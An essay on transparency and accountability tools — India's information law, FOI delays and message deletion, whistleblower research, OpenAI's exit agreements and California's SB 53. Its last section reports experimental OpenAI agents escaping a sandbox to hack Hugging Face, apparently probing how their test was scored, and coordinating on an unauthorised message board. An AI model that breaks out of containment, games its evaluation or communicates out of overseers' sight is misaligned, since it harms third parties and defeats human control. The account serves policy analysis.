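*Is transparency an effective anti-corruption strategy?* (Peisakhin and Pinto, 2010) describes an experiment in Delhi that tested whether India's Right to Information Act could help poor people get something that usually required a bribe. The researchers worked with slum dwellers applying for ration cards, which entitle a household to subsidised food, and divided them into four groups. The first group only applied, the second added a supporting letter from a local charity, and the third paid a bribe through a middleman. The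 fourth applied and then filed a request under the Act, asking what had happened to the application and how long such applications normally took.

Applicants who bribed got their cards in an average of 82 days, and those who filed an information request got theirs in 120. Most of the others were still waiting after a year, and the charity's letter was almost useless. Yale Alumni Magazine reports that the bribe cost at least $20 and the request 25 cents. The World's *Study finds Right To Info as good as bribery* (2016) adds that the 120 days include the weeks before applicants filed their requests, so the law worked faster than the comparison suggests.

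Peisakhin (2012), in *Transparency and Corruption*, extended the test to middle-class applicants and to voter registration. Information requests again produced much faster results than the ordinary procedure, according to *Using RTI Rivals Bribery in Fighting Bureaucracy* (2011).

The requests revealed little newsworthy information. They worked because a particular clerk had to explain a delay in writing, and Indian law allows a personal fine of 250 rupees for each day that an officer fails to answer. In the deterrence condition, *G* was the clerk's share of a small bribe, so even a modest *L* exceeded it. A minister hiding a scandal has much more to gain from silence, so the Delhi result provides little evidence about whether a request would make the minister disclose it.

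### Publicity for legislators

*The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Malesky, Schuler and Tran, 2012) reports an experiment that tested publicity, rather than information requests, on more powerful people, the delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly. Session transcripts were already public, but in files of 200 pages or more, and tallying one delegate's record took the researchers and several assistants over a month. In 2010 the online newspaper VietnamNet published a web page for each of 144 randomly chosen delegates, with their speeches and a scorecard of how many questions they asked and how many were critical. Another 318 delegates were the control group.

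On average, the pages did not change how the delegates performed, but the effect depended on how many people could read them. Where about 8 per cent of the population subscribed to the internet, the rate in Vietnam's two main cities, delegates with a page asked fewer questions and criticised ministers less than the control group. They were also 10 per cent less likely to win re-election the next year. Voters do not seem to have caused the lower re-election rate. Party officials declined to renominate some of the delegates with pages and put others in harder districts. Malesky and colleagues conclude that exposure without free elections can make legislators more obedient, because the party leadership sees the information and has power over them.

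*Sunshine works* (Anderson 2013), a World Bank paper, disputes that reading. More than 80 per cent of delegates came from places with too few internet users for the harmful effect to appear, and the same calculations give a small positive effect for them, indistinguishable from chance. The two groups also differed somewhat before the experiment began. The evidence of silencing therefore depends on a minority of delegates, those from urban areas, but the evidence of worse re-election results does not.

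In a Delhi experiment that Fisman and colleagues cite, researchers told randomly chosen city councillors that a newspaper would report on their performance before the next election, using data obtained under the information law. The councillors moved spending towards toilets and drains in slums, and their parties became more likely to nominate them again. This is clearer evidence of a change in officials' conduct than studies of asset declarations have produced. But the experiment relied on researchers to compile the data and a newspaper to promise publication, and few information requests have either.

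### Delay, deletion and the chilling effect

Agencies can weaken an information law by answering late. In January 2015 a requester asked Chicago's police for video of an officer shooting Laquan McDonald, a teenager, the previous year. The mayor faced an election in February. The city refused the request, then fought it in court, and the video came out in November. In ProMarket (2026), Fisman, Malatinszky and Yegen use the case to illustrate a wider pattern in their findings. An approaching election made no difference to how agencies responded across all states, but in the most corrupt quarter of states it raised the chance of a rejection, or of a delay until after the vote, by about 11 percentage points, or roughly 30 per cent. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Preemptive FOIA Suits Chill Transparency Across the U.S* describes American agencies that have gone further and sued the requester first.

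Officials can also avoid creating records, or destroy them. An inquiry into a failed energy subsidy in Northern Ireland found that people had deliberately left meetings unrecorded to frustrate requests. During the pandemic, Vaughan Gething, later first minister of Wales, told colleagues in a chat that he was deleting its messages because they could "be captured in an FoI". Scotland's national clinical director called deletion a "pre-bed ritual". Worthy (2025) collects these cases in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20* and adds that ministers used private email for government business until the law covered it, and that WhatsApp is now harder for the law to cover. Customer checks can also push people towards channels that are harder to monitor, but here the people switching channels helped to write the rules.

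Politicians complain more broadly that the law has a chilling effect, because people who expect publication stop giving frank advice or stop writing it down. Tony Blair, whose government passed the UK Act, later called it "not practical for government" for this reason. The Constitution Unit at University College London looked for the effect in a two-year study of central government, for which it interviewed about 100 people (Hazell and Glover 2011, *The Impact of Freedom of Information on Whitehall*). It interviewed 20 more for a separate project on policy-making.

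Robert Hazell divided the chilling effect into less thorough advice from officials, less frank discussion among ministers and poorer written records. According to the *Note of meeting between Lord Burns and Professor Hazell* (2015), ministers strongly believed in the effect, while officials were more relaxed because they knew that any given piece of advice was unlikely to be requested. Hazell found no strong evidence that the Act itself had caused a chilling effect, and pointed to tighter budgets and the move to electronic files as other reasons for poor record-keeping. Kingsley Napley (2012) reports that Hazell's unit told a parliamentary review in 2012 that advice had not got worse, but conceded that the written record was sometimes less full and frank than the advice itself.

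Worthy, who worked on the unit's research, now distinguishes the Act's effect on officials from its effect on senior politicians. Civil servants told the researchers that they would get into more trouble for lacking a record than for having one, and public bodies have not rushed to use the exemptions that protect policy advice. He sees some signs of a chilling effect among senior politicians. But interviews are weak evidence, because ministers who want a narrower law have a reason to exaggerate the harm and civil servants have a professional reason to deny keeping poor records. The deleted messages are stronger evidence because they don't rely on the senders' own accounts of how the Act affected them.

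An absolute exemption for the most sensitive papers would remove the reason to hide them, but it would also let officials hide other documents. Hazell told Lord Burns that in countries with an absolute exemption for cabinet papers, officials sometimes attached other documents to them to make those exempt too.

### Who files requests

Lawmakers usually defend these laws as tools for citizens and journalists. Journalists made only 7.6 per cent of 229,000 requests to 85 US federal agencies, according to *Who files the most FOIA requests?* (Schouten, 2017). Businesses, law firms and private individuals made far more.

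The legal scholar Margaret Kwoka examined agencies' own request logs for *FOIA, Inc* (Kwoka, 2016), and some of her counts appear in her testimony on fees (Kwoka, 2022). Commercial requesters filed 69 per cent of requests at the Securities and Exchange Commission, 75 per cent at the Food and Drug Administration and 79 per cent at the Environmental Protection Agency. At the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the armed forces, they filed 96 per cent. Some companies obtain the records solely to resell them. One charged $1,800 a year for access to a database of the logistics agency's contracts, according to a review on Jotwell. Across the federal government, however, Kwoka estimates that about 54 per cent of requests, some 461,000 out of 860,000 a year, come from people seeking immigration records about themselves, often because they have no other way to get them.

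These requests are legitimate, but they take up staff time that could go to requests about government conduct. Kwoka would have agencies publish routinely requested records on a schedule, without restricting commercial users. Scheduled publication would free staff for other work and end the resale business. Hazell does not see commercial requests as an abuse either, because knowing about forthcoming tenders helps new firms compete with established suppliers.

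Journalists are also more important than their small share suggests. Posner-Ferdman and Cuillier (2025) found that US states with fewer newspapers for their size complied worse with their own records laws. This is only a correlation, but it fits the stronger results that Cordis and Warren found in states with more media coverage.

### What requests reveal about AI companies

Freedom of information laws apply to public bodies. A frontier developer has no duty to answer a request, so outsiders can use these laws only to get records about it that a government holds.

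Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had said publicly that he used ChatGPT in his work. His department received a request for his full chat history on 14 January 2025 and withheld the information on 11 February, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). The department also refused the first request from Chris Stokel-Walker, a journalist writing for New Scientist, but released records once he limited it to queries that Kyle had made "in an official capacity", according to London Freelance's *What's been advising government on 'AI' policy?*. The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice* reports that Kyle had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on and what "quantum" meant. New Scientist believed this was the first test anywhere of whether information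 laws cover conversations with a chatbot, according to Willison's *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle* (2025).

The public learned something about a minister from the release, but almost nothing about OpenAI. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) argues that the public should also be able to see the data and programming behind a chatbot's answers, since these shape public policy as human advisers do. But an agency that rents access to a model does not hold its training data or code, so officials could not release them even if they wanted to.

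Contracts are more revealing but slow to obtain. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept had to sue to see them and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, as reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). The companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The report appeared 14 months after the signing, when the Pentagon had already fallen out with Anthropic. Democracy Forward sued in October 2025 because four federal agencies had not answered its questions about the use of AI in writing regulations, according to Mintz (2025).

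The case closest to frontier safety is about the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. The administration said it had finished the framework by 1 August 2026 but did not publish it. Protect Democracy requested the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis that month, then sued on 1 September (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In its complaint, the group argued that the records would be useful only for weeks, because Congress might have to vote on related legal protections by 30 September (Protect Democracy, 2026).

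Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government responded on 30 October, having found 30 records totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. The accompanying index listed a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages to AI companies about "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before release. The government said it had derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists submitted to it for national security purposes, so it claimed the exemption for commercial secrets as well as the one for national security. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

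The commercial exemption matters most for AI companies because it can cover whatever they give a regulator in confidence. In 2019 the US Supreme Court made the exemption easier to use, ruling that an agency need not show that release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. Legislators can also exempt a whole category of records from public records requests, as California did with the incident reports that SB 53 requires.

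## Whistleblower protection and rewards, from securities fraud to AI companies

The incident reports that California keeps confidential could be wrong or incomplete, and employees of the company that filed them are the people most likely to know. If a frontier developer says publicly that it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons, the engineers assigned to the tests know whether they ran them. They may also know about decisions that a records request could not uncover because nobody wrote them down. Employees who report wrongdoing or danger at their organisation to a manager, an authority or the press are called whistleblowers.

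Checking a company's disclosures requires evidence that the company does not control, but it has a good deal of control over its employees because it pays them, can dismiss them and may owe them shares. Legislators have tried to reduce that control in three ways. Protection from retaliation makes it unlawful to sack or demote employees for reporting, and lets them sue. A secure channel lets them report without their manager learning their name. A reward gives them part of the money the government recovers.

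US laws combine whistleblower protection and rewards differently, so researchers can compare them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, gave employees of listed companies job protection and a confidential channel to the board's audit committee, but no money. The False Claims Act, a Civil War law that Congress strengthened in 1986, lets private people sue companies that have defrauded the federal government and keep 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 brought rewards to securities law. Under the act, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties in successful cases where these exceed $1 million, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

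### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started from shareholder lawsuits, dropped those that judges had dismissed or companies had settled for less than $3 million, and read about 800 news articles per case to find who first exposed the fraud. They applied this test strictly, crediting Enron's exposure to the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than to Sherron Watkins, the executive whom the press calls the Enron whistleblower.

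The companies revealed about 30 per cent of the frauds. Among the other 152, employees were the largest single source, at 17 per cent. Auditors exposed about 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. Employees had an advantage because they came across the evidence in their normal work, while an outside investigator had to look for it.

In healthcare, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, against 14 per cent in other industries. False Claims Act rewards are often available there because the US government pays many of the bills. The gap remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for whether an industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had. The study includes fewer than 30 employee whistleblowers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. The study also excludes frauds that nobody discovered.

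Job protection alone had no visible effect. After Sarbanes-Oxley, employees' share of fraud exposures fell from 18 to 13 per cent. This does not prove that fewer employees came forward, since auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 per cent as their responsibilities grew. But Dyck and colleagues suggest that a protected job is worth little to someone whose colleagues shun them, or whose employer goes bankrupt after the fraud is exposed.

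Protection appears to work better in workplace safety. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) found that injuries fell substantially in US states that stopped employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Part of the fall may be due to the protection for compensation claims. A worker who reports a dangerous machine also has a personal reason to want it fixed, which an accountant who reports false revenue figures usually lacks.

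### Whether companies behave better

Whistleblowing may deter fraud as well as expose it. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) found that, compared with similar companies, those accused by an employee misreported less and avoided tax less aggressively for at least two years after the year of the allegation. The sample was 317 large listed companies whose employees had complained of retaliation to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, between 2003 and 2010, according to Newswise's *Whistleblowers make a difference*. Some of this improvement might have happened anyway, because employees are more likely to complain when a company's accounting is at its worst.

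The Dodd-Frank rewards reached almost every listed US company at the same time, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Berger and Lee used companies that were already exposed to state whistleblower laws. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had their own False Claims Acts covering financial fraud. If a state's pension fund held shares in a company that falsified its accounts, the company could be liable for defrauding the state, and a whistleblower could earn a reward. Dodd-Frank therefore changed less at these companies. The estimated probability of fraud fell by 12 to 22 per cent at companies that had not faced a state law, relative to those that had. The state laws themselves had reduced it by 11.5 per cent, with a larger effect where the financial incentives were stronger.

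The percentages are relative. Berger and Lee combine the midpoint of their range, 17 per cent, with an estimate that 11.2 per cent of large listed companies are engaged in fraud:

0.112 × 0.17 ≈ 0.019

So the rewards would have kept about 1.9 per cent of large companies out of fraud. Berger and Lee measured fraud indirectly, with a score that estimates the chance of manipulation from patterns in a company's accounts. A company that had learned to cheat in ways the score misses would also appear to have improved. They did not assess the programme's cost.

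Tax evasion offers a cleaner test of whether a leak frightens people it does not name. Heinrich Kieber, a computer technician at LGT Bank in Liechtenstein, copied customer files and sold a disc of them to German intelligence for about €4.2 million. The leak became public on 14 February 2008, when German police raided the premises of Klaus Zumwinkel, the head of Deutsche Post. *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (Johannesen and Stolper, 2017) found that deposits held by foreign households and firms in tax havens fell by more than 10 per cent that quarter relative to deposits in other international banking centres. Deposits between banks showed no similar fall, which makes the financial crisis a less likely cause.

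Investors also thought the leak would hurt the business. Johannesen and Stolper tracked 46 listed Swiss banks with known links to tax evasion, not including the bank that had lost the files. Over four days, their shares did 2.2 per cent worse than normal market movements would predict, and the shares of those that US prosecutors later investigated did 6.1 per cent worse. Swiss banks with no known link had no unusual losses. Twelve later disclosures, including the Panama Papers, had much weaker effects. Johannesen and Stolper suggest that evaders and bankers learned from the first leak that a leak could happen, so they learned little from the later ones. In the deterrence condition, *d* rose sharply once and then hardly changed. The fall in deposits does not show that the owners started paying tax, because they could have moved their money into other assets.

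How a regulator responds affects how many people come forward. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that after OSHA issued a press release, whistleblower tips rose by about 15 per cent at nearby workplaces in the same industry. The additional tips led to more inspections, more detected violations and fewer injuries. A regulator that acts visibly can therefore make violations more likely to be discovered as well as punished.

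### Weak tips and bypassed managers

Critics say rewards attract meritless claims and encourage employees to go straight to the government when the company could have fixed the problem itself. Some figures support the critics. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) reported in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* that only half of the people who sued under the False Claims Act had first raised the matter internally, and that only 30 per cent of the cases ended in a settlement.

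The later version of the paper, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), tests whether bigger rewards make either problem worse. It covers more than 5,000 lawsuits from 1994 to 2012 and uses three appeals court decisions that improved whistleblowers' financial prospects in only some parts of the United States. Where prospects improved, people filed 6.9 per cent more lawsuits. A larger share of them settled, and the Justice Department investigated the average allegation for 36.5 per cent longer, which suggests it found more worth pursuing. The share of whistleblowers who had reported internally first did not fall.

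Dyck and colleagues likewise found a smaller proportion of frivolous shareholder suits in healthcare than in other industries. Employees who bypass their managers may have good reason to. According to the 2019 version, they do so more often at companies with weak governance, which are also less likely to investigate a complaint and more likely to punish the employee who made it. Employees whose managers solved the problem don't appear in the data, since they had nothing left to sue over.

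US securities law encourages employees to report to the regulator in one respect. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only those who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who tells only a manager has to rely on the weaker remedies in Sarbanes-Oxley. The SEC's reward rules partly offset this, because an employee who reports internally has 120 days to bring the same information to the SEC and still counts as having reported it on the date of the internal report.

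The objection about weak tips is stronger when it concerns staffing. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, according to the employment law firm Outten & Golden, which also describes the agency's enforcement staff as lean. In fiscal year 2026, the agency filed 348 enforcement actions and obtained orders for $1.095 billion (SEC, 2026). Most tips therefore cannot lead to a case of their own, but staff still have to read them to find the few that do.

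The SEC made 65 whistleblower awards worth more than $158 million in the 2026 fiscal year, up from 48 awards worth $60 million the year before. These latest figures come from Smoak (2026), *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, published by a law firm that represents whistleblowers. Smoak still considers the agency less generous than in its years of very large awards. The awards are a poor measure of how many tips were useful, because cases take years and no award is due unless the penalties exceed $1 million.

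Good tips seem to strengthen a case. ASU Now's *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) describes a study in which a whistleblower's involvement was associated with an 8.5 per cent higher likelihood of monetary sanctions on the company and a 6.6 per cent higher likelihood of criminal sanctions against employees. Whistleblowers may also be more willing to come forward when the evidence is already strong, which would produce the same pattern.

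### What happens to the people who report

Ten of the 27 employee whistleblowers whom Dyck and colleagues examined in detail concealed their identity. Of the 17 who gave their names, 14 lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Many had to move to another industry, and often to another town. Whistleblowers who won reward lawsuits did far better, and the three whose cases had settled received between $35 million and $70 million each.

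Seventeen people is a very small sample. Dey and colleagues followed as many as 1,168 whistleblowers, and retaliation was again common. In their lawsuits, more than a third of employees said the company had fired them, about 16 per cent reported harassment, and only 21 per cent reported no retaliation. But the average whistleblower found another job within about a year. Among 89 whose careers the researchers could trace on a professional networking site, 52 per cent moved to an equally good or better job, and 10 per cent moved to a worse one.

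Whistleblowers' annual income was $5,500 to $6,500 (7.3 to 8.6 per cent) lower than that of comparable colleagues, even ten years after the lawsuit. The expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover the larger loss for more than 21 years, but this average combines large payments to some people with nothing for the many whose cases fail. The income figures are rough because Dey and colleagues inferred them from the median income of each person's neighbourhood. They found no meaningful difference in divorces or legal trouble.

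### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

An employee of a frontier developer can have much more to lose than $6,500 a year. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were worth more than all their other savings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly, refused to sign. He estimated that the shares he risked losing were about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

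Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known about the clause and the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. OpenAI removed the clause and released most former employees from their promise. Even if the company never enforced the clause, the threat could have kept people quiet. Because of the secrecy, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent by choice.

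In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish employees who go public after other routes have failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. The following month, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to waive federal whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before disclosing information to the authorities. SEC rules prohibit companies from obstructing such reports.

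The letter also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws leave a gap, because they protect people who report illegal conduct while "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". Suppose a developer cuts its safety testing from three months to one week to release a model before a competitor. An engineer might be right to think this reckless, but if no law sets a minimum testing period, the engineer has no breach to report. The accountants and nurses in the studies above did not have this problem, because fraud was already a crime.

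A disclosure duty narrows the gap. If a law forbids materially false statements about safety, a developer that promises three months of testing and carries out one week may have broken it, and an engineer who knows this has a possible violation to report. The same facts can also amount to securities fraud if the company made the promise to investors. Employees still have little to report if their company promises very little.

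### Who is protected in California

SB 53, in force since January 2026, does more than ban false statements. It protects employees who report a violation of the act, or who report activities by a frontier developer that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if those activities are legal. The threshold is high, because a catastrophic risk must be one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

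An employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The developer may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent such a report. A promise like OpenAI's therefore could not lawfully stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Larger developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to their directors at least quarterly. These sections do not protect reports to journalists.

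The law's definition of a covered employee has drawn the most criticism. Earlier drafts covered employees generally, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on severe risks. Late amendments narrowed the definition to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the training computers, or a salesperson who learns that a customer received a model without its safeguards, may fall outside it. Contractors and the staff of outside evaluators are also excluded.

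These employees still have some protection. An older California law covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of state or federal law, including SB 53, to an authority. The amendments therefore removed the most protection from people outside the safety teams who see a grave danger that breaks no law. The companies could argue that such people are more likely to misjudge a technical risk. But a narrow definition gives a developer some influence over who is protected, since the developer writes the job descriptions.

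### The European channel and the bill in Congress

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers a much wider group, including contractors, shareholders, volunteers and former employees. Since 2 August 2026 it has expressly applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report, or if the public is in imminent danger. Dey and colleagues note that it does not require member states to pay rewards.

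The legal gap is smaller in Europe because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, so failing to do so is a breach. The directive also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, even if it is not strictly unlawful. Protecting people who work outside Europe is harder. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels, but would struggle to use European law to get a job back from an American employer.

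In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover employees and contractors in any role, and protect reports of security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, go to court if the department took too long, and recover double their lost pay. The bill would also stop employers from using contracts to waive these rights. In October 2026, the nonprofit National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for Congress to pass it.

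Without such a law, employees have to show that their warnings fall under older ones. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in November 2025. He alleged that it had fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that it had gutted a safety plan after showing it to investors who then funded the company. Figure denied the allegations and said it had fired him for poor performance. His warnings concerned physical injury and possible deception of investors, both of which existing law covers. A researcher who thinks a language model might one day escape its developer's control would find it harder to identify a law that has been broken.

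Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers a reward, although the evidence for rewards is stronger than for job protection alone. Copying the SEC's programme would not be enough, because SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a single violation could never exceed the SEC's threshold for an award. Even without the threshold, an award of 30 per cent of the fine would be at most $300,000, less than many researchers at these companies hold in shares. Rewards might also attract more weak tips in AI than in fraud cases. A False Claims Act suit pays only if the government recovers money, which discourages people with a poor case, whereas a warning about a disaster that has not happened may be impossible to prove right or wrong.

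## California's SB 53 and the attack on Hugging Face

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. The law's first large test came in July 2026, about six months after it took effect, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers.

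### What developers must publish

The law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. At 400 trillion operations a second, one chip would need almost 8,000 years to perform that many, and 100,000 chips would need about a month. The total includes later fine-tuning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages. Companies above the threshold whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers" and have most of the duties.

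SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe how the company judges whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside assessors and protects the model's weights. It must also cover models used inside the company, including the danger that a model gets around human oversight. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

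The law sets no minimum standard for danger thresholds or safeguards. Each company chooses its own, but breaks the law if it ignores them. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier draft required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether they had followed their own rules. Legislators removed both requirements, so nobody outside the company has to check that it follows its framework.

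A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. For smaller frontier developers, the report can contain little more than the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and how much outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must explain why and keep the unredacted text for five years.

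This report is due only when a company makes a model available to others. While a model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer does not have to publish any report about it. Instead, it sends summaries of any internal-use risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

The law also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

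### A fine worth 13 minutes of sales

Only the state's attorney general can sue under the law, for up to $1 million per violation depending on how serious it is. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Those 92 days contain 132,480 minutes, so the company's sales came to about $75,000 a minute:

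1,000,000 ÷ 75,000 ≈ 13 minutes

Like the STOCK Act's $200 fee, a fine this small can do little by itself to deter violations. Fines for separate violations add up, but even a company that unlawfully failed to report 80 incidents could owe $80 million, which OpenAI would take in within 18 hours. The fine applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and tell the truth, but the law sets no penalty for those that don't.

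### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In an early accusation under SB 53, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said in February 2026 that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without following its own framework. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring extra safeguards for models at that level against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions.

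OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards for models that have strong hacking skills and can also work alone for long periods. It said it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone for that long, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

Without a published framework, the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare the release with. But OpenAI wrote the rule and could then explain what it had meant by it, which is an advantage for a company under suspicion. A precise framework also makes violations easier for critics to identify, so the law gives companies a reason to write vaguely. The draft that required specific detail would have made vague writing harder.

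### The attack

Five months later, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on experimental models in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. California alleges that OpenAI leaves out or removes the safeguards of its public products when it trains and experiments with models. There can be a good reason for this, since testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to hack, but it makes the sandbox much more important.

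Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents escaped and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but did not affect its other customer-facing models and applications.

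Hugging Face believed the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found in its August 2026 report that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. It also found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board.

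OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state alleges that in the preceding weeks the company missed or ignored signs that its agents were already outside the sandbox and misusing other organisations' resources.

### Why the attack fell below the reporting threshold

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both deadlines run from discovery, so a company that monitors its models poorly can report later. Neither deadline applied to the attack on Hugging Face. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet the reporting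 threshold.

The definition of a critical safety incident has four clauses, and the wording of the first three clearly supports the state's conclusion.

The first covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if death or bodily injury results. The agents took data from a company that stores other people's models, but nobody was hurt. The law's whistleblower chapter has a broader version of this clause that also counts property damage, but that version does not govern what companies must report.

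Under the second clause, a developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. The attack was the kind of event the law covers, because its list of catastrophic risks includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But nothing Hugging Face or OpenAI has reported comes near the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

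The third covers loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but again there were no injuries.

The fourth clause is the only one that requires no harm, and the state's conclusion about it is open to argument. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". It excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so that exclusion may not apply. Breaking through a technical barrier is not necessarily deceptive, however, and the law doesn't define a material increase in risk. One could reasonably argue that hundreds of agents coordinating an attack from inside a supposedly sealed environment demonstrates such an increase. The developer,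 which has an obvious interest in the answer, is the first to judge whether the clause applies.

The law also defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The past tense leaves room to argue that an experimental model is not covered until its training is finished, even though a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as training begins. In August 2026 OpenAI asked for the law to cover models still in training. Legislators had little time to act on the request, because California's constitution stops them from passing most bills after 31 August in even-numbered years. The next session opens on 7 December.

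OpenAI's proposal would close a gap, and the company deserves some credit for making it. The change would be a small burden for OpenAI, which had already made the attack public, and it would bind competitors too. But the proposal would not have made the attack reportable on its own, because the first three clauses would still require injuries or a catastrophe, and the fourth would still depend on what counts as deception.

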